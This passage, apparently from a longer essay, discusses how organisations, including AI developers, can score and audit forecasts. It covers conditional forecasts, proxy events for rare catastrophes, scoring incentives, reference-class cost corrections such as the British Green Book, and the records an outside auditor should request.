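Comparing errors on wanted and unwanted outcomes is the weakest of the three checks because luck affects every outcome. The other two compare forecasts with each other, so the company can measure the gap before any results arrive. But even a 20-point gap is slightly larger than the effect of supporting a team in the football study, and careful forecasters giving probabilities will probably show less bias than fans. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many forecasts, so most companies will have to combine several years' records. Failing to detect a gap in one year's forecasts does not show that the separation works.

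### When a warning prevents the problem

A good forecast can look wrong because somebody acted on it. In the running example, the engineer gives the classifier a 35% chance of being ready by 1 June. If management responds by adding five engineers and the classifier is ready on time, her forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.42, even though it may have been the most useful one of the year.

The remedy is to forecast under stated conditions, such as a 35% chance with the present team and a 50% chance with five more engineers. The company scores only the forecast whose condition came true and voids the other. This also stops a forecaster from excusing every false alarm by saying that her warning fixed the problem, because she has to estimate beforehand how much the fix would change the probability.

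Conditional forecasts have their own bias, though. Managers add engineers mostly to projects that are going badly, so those projects may succeed less than 50% of the time even if the forecaster judged the effect of extra staff correctly. She should update both forecasts on the day management decides, when she knows what the managers know, and the company should score the updated forecasts. The company should also keep a list of warnings that changed a plan, because otherwise auditors will give her no credit for them.

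### Catastrophes are too rare to score

A year without a catastrophe is little evidence about how high the risk is, and ten years would not be much more. The chance of a decade without one is about 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and about 90% if it is 1%.

Estimates about the distant future are hard to check even when the event is common. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge.

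A company can instead score forecasts of earlier events on the path to a catastrophe. For misuse of a model, it might forecast how many jailbreaks a red team will find in 200 hours, what share of planted attacks the monitors will flag, and how long staff will take to respond. Each of these forecasts can be checked within weeks.

The company also has to write down in advance how the results will change its estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood. For example, it could commit to raising its risk rating if the monitors flag fewer than 80% of planted attacks. Without such a rule, its forecasters could overestimate the monitors four quarters in a row while the company still reports the risk as "low".

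This evidence is still indirect. A forecaster who predicts jailbreaks well may know nothing about how many people want to build a weapon, and a disaster may happen in a way that nobody listed.

### How scoring changes the forecasts

The Brier score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about her average score. If she believes an event is 80% likely, she can expect a score of 0.16 for saying so, 0.18 for saying 95%, and 0.25 for saying 50%, where lower is better. But if her manager remembers only her confident misses, she will move her answers towards 50%.

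Choosing easy questions is a more serious problem. Someone who rates ten near-certainties at 98% gets a score of 0.0004 if they all happen, while a colleague who correctly rates ten hard questions at 60% can expect 0.24. Prieto found that the grant-maker's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones, and suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. The company should have somebody else choose the questions, and should compare people only on questions they all answered.

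Calibration alone is also a poor goal, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving every project the average success rate. The grant-maker scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on the part of the Brier score that measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Its staff had made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

If a company knows that its teams are too optimistic, it can adjust their forecasts before using them. The British government has done this with public projects for over 20 years. Its guide to appraising public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), requires officials to raise estimates of cost and duration, and lower estimates of benefits, by an amount based on their own organisation's past errors. Officials without such records can use the standard percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*.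 As a team deals with specific risks, it may reduce the adjustment in proportion.

The rule appears to have reduced cost overruns. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after the rule came in. On average they cost 5% more than estimated, compared with 38% for 50 earlier public projects. The government had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. In the United States, which did not use the method, officials aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of projects stayed within budget.

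This is weaker evidence than it looks. Park took the 38% from an older study that covered many kinds of public projects, and could include only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst. A bigger budget also reduces overruns automatically. If a project would have cost 38% more than its estimate, adding 40% to the estimate turns the overrun into a small saving, even if nobody has become better at estimating or building. That is fine if the aim is a realistic budget, but the correction works only on average, and individual projects still ranged from 58% under their estimates to 176% over.

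In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on such corrections and found mostly favourable but mixed results. In one study of dams, corrected estimates would have stopped some bad projects, but also some worthwhile ones. The reviewers also note that nobody has a good rule for how much to shrink the adjustment when a team says it has dealt with a risk. A percentage correction also cannot fix a starting estimate that is far too low. In *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?*, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) points out that the correction for HS2, a British high-speed railway, was added to such an estimate.

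Teams can also offset a correction they know about. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that project sponsors may submit lower estimates because they expect an increase later. Suppose an AI developer's management learns from the 20 milestones to read every "80%" as 55%. A team that wants the board to see 80% will start writing 99%. Management then applies a bigger discount, and other teams raise their numbers to keep up. Eventually every team reports a 99% chance, and the board can no longer tell which projects are likely to succeed.

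A company can detect this by tracking the uncorrected forecasts. If they climb from 80% to 90% while the success rate stays at 55%, teams are probably raising their forecasts to offset the discount. Scoring the uncorrected forecasts gives teams a reason not to do this. The correction is also uncertain, because with 11 successes in 20, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 37% to 71%.

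It is better to get a forecast from someone without a stake in the outcome than to discount a forecast from someone with one. Jørgensen recommends keeping anyone who knows the desired answer out of the estimating. If the estimate then exceeds the budget, he advises cutting features from the project rather than lowering the estimate.

### What an outsider should ask to see

An investor, regulator or outside evaluator needs more than the organisation chart. The following records show whether the forecasts were any good:

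- **A numbered list of every forecast**, with the date, the probability, the exact question and the person who chose it. Gaps in the numbering need an explanation.
- **The verdicts**, including who made each one. The outsider should pick ten at random and judge them again from the original evidence.
- **Everything overdue, void or withdrawn**, with reasons.
- **The forecasts from before and after people saw the target**, and the owners' forecasts beside the non-owners'.
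- **Signed errors for wanted and unwanted outcomes separately.** If the company combines them, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.
- **Any corrections**, with the original numbers.
- **The papers for the last three major releases**, showing which forecast reached the decision-makers and what they did about it.
- **The earlier events that the company uses to check its catastrophe estimates**, and the rule for changing those estimates.

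A company that started keeping separate forecasts last year will have too few results for a meaningful score. An outsider can still check whether the forecast questions are precise, whether people who aren't responsible for the targets answered them, and whether anyone has recorded the failures.

Much of this can be public. Prieto's audit gives total numbers, a calibration chart and a few sample questions without listing every grant. GiveWell goes further by publishing its forecasts about individual grants and has offered prizes for outsiders' comments on some of them. An AI developer has more to hide, but it could safely publish a statement like this one:

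> In 2027 we made 90 forecasts about safety work, and 64 came due. An outside auditor scored 58 of those, and the other six were void because the plan changed. Project teams gave 20 milestones about an 80% chance and reached 11 of them. Independent forecasters gave the same milestones an average chance of 60%. We changed four plans because of a forecast.

A rival would learn nothing from this about the company's models or methods. If a category contains only two or three forecasts, readers might guess which projects they concern, so the company should combine small categories and wait to publish them until the projects are no longer sensitive. The auditor still needs to see the full list.
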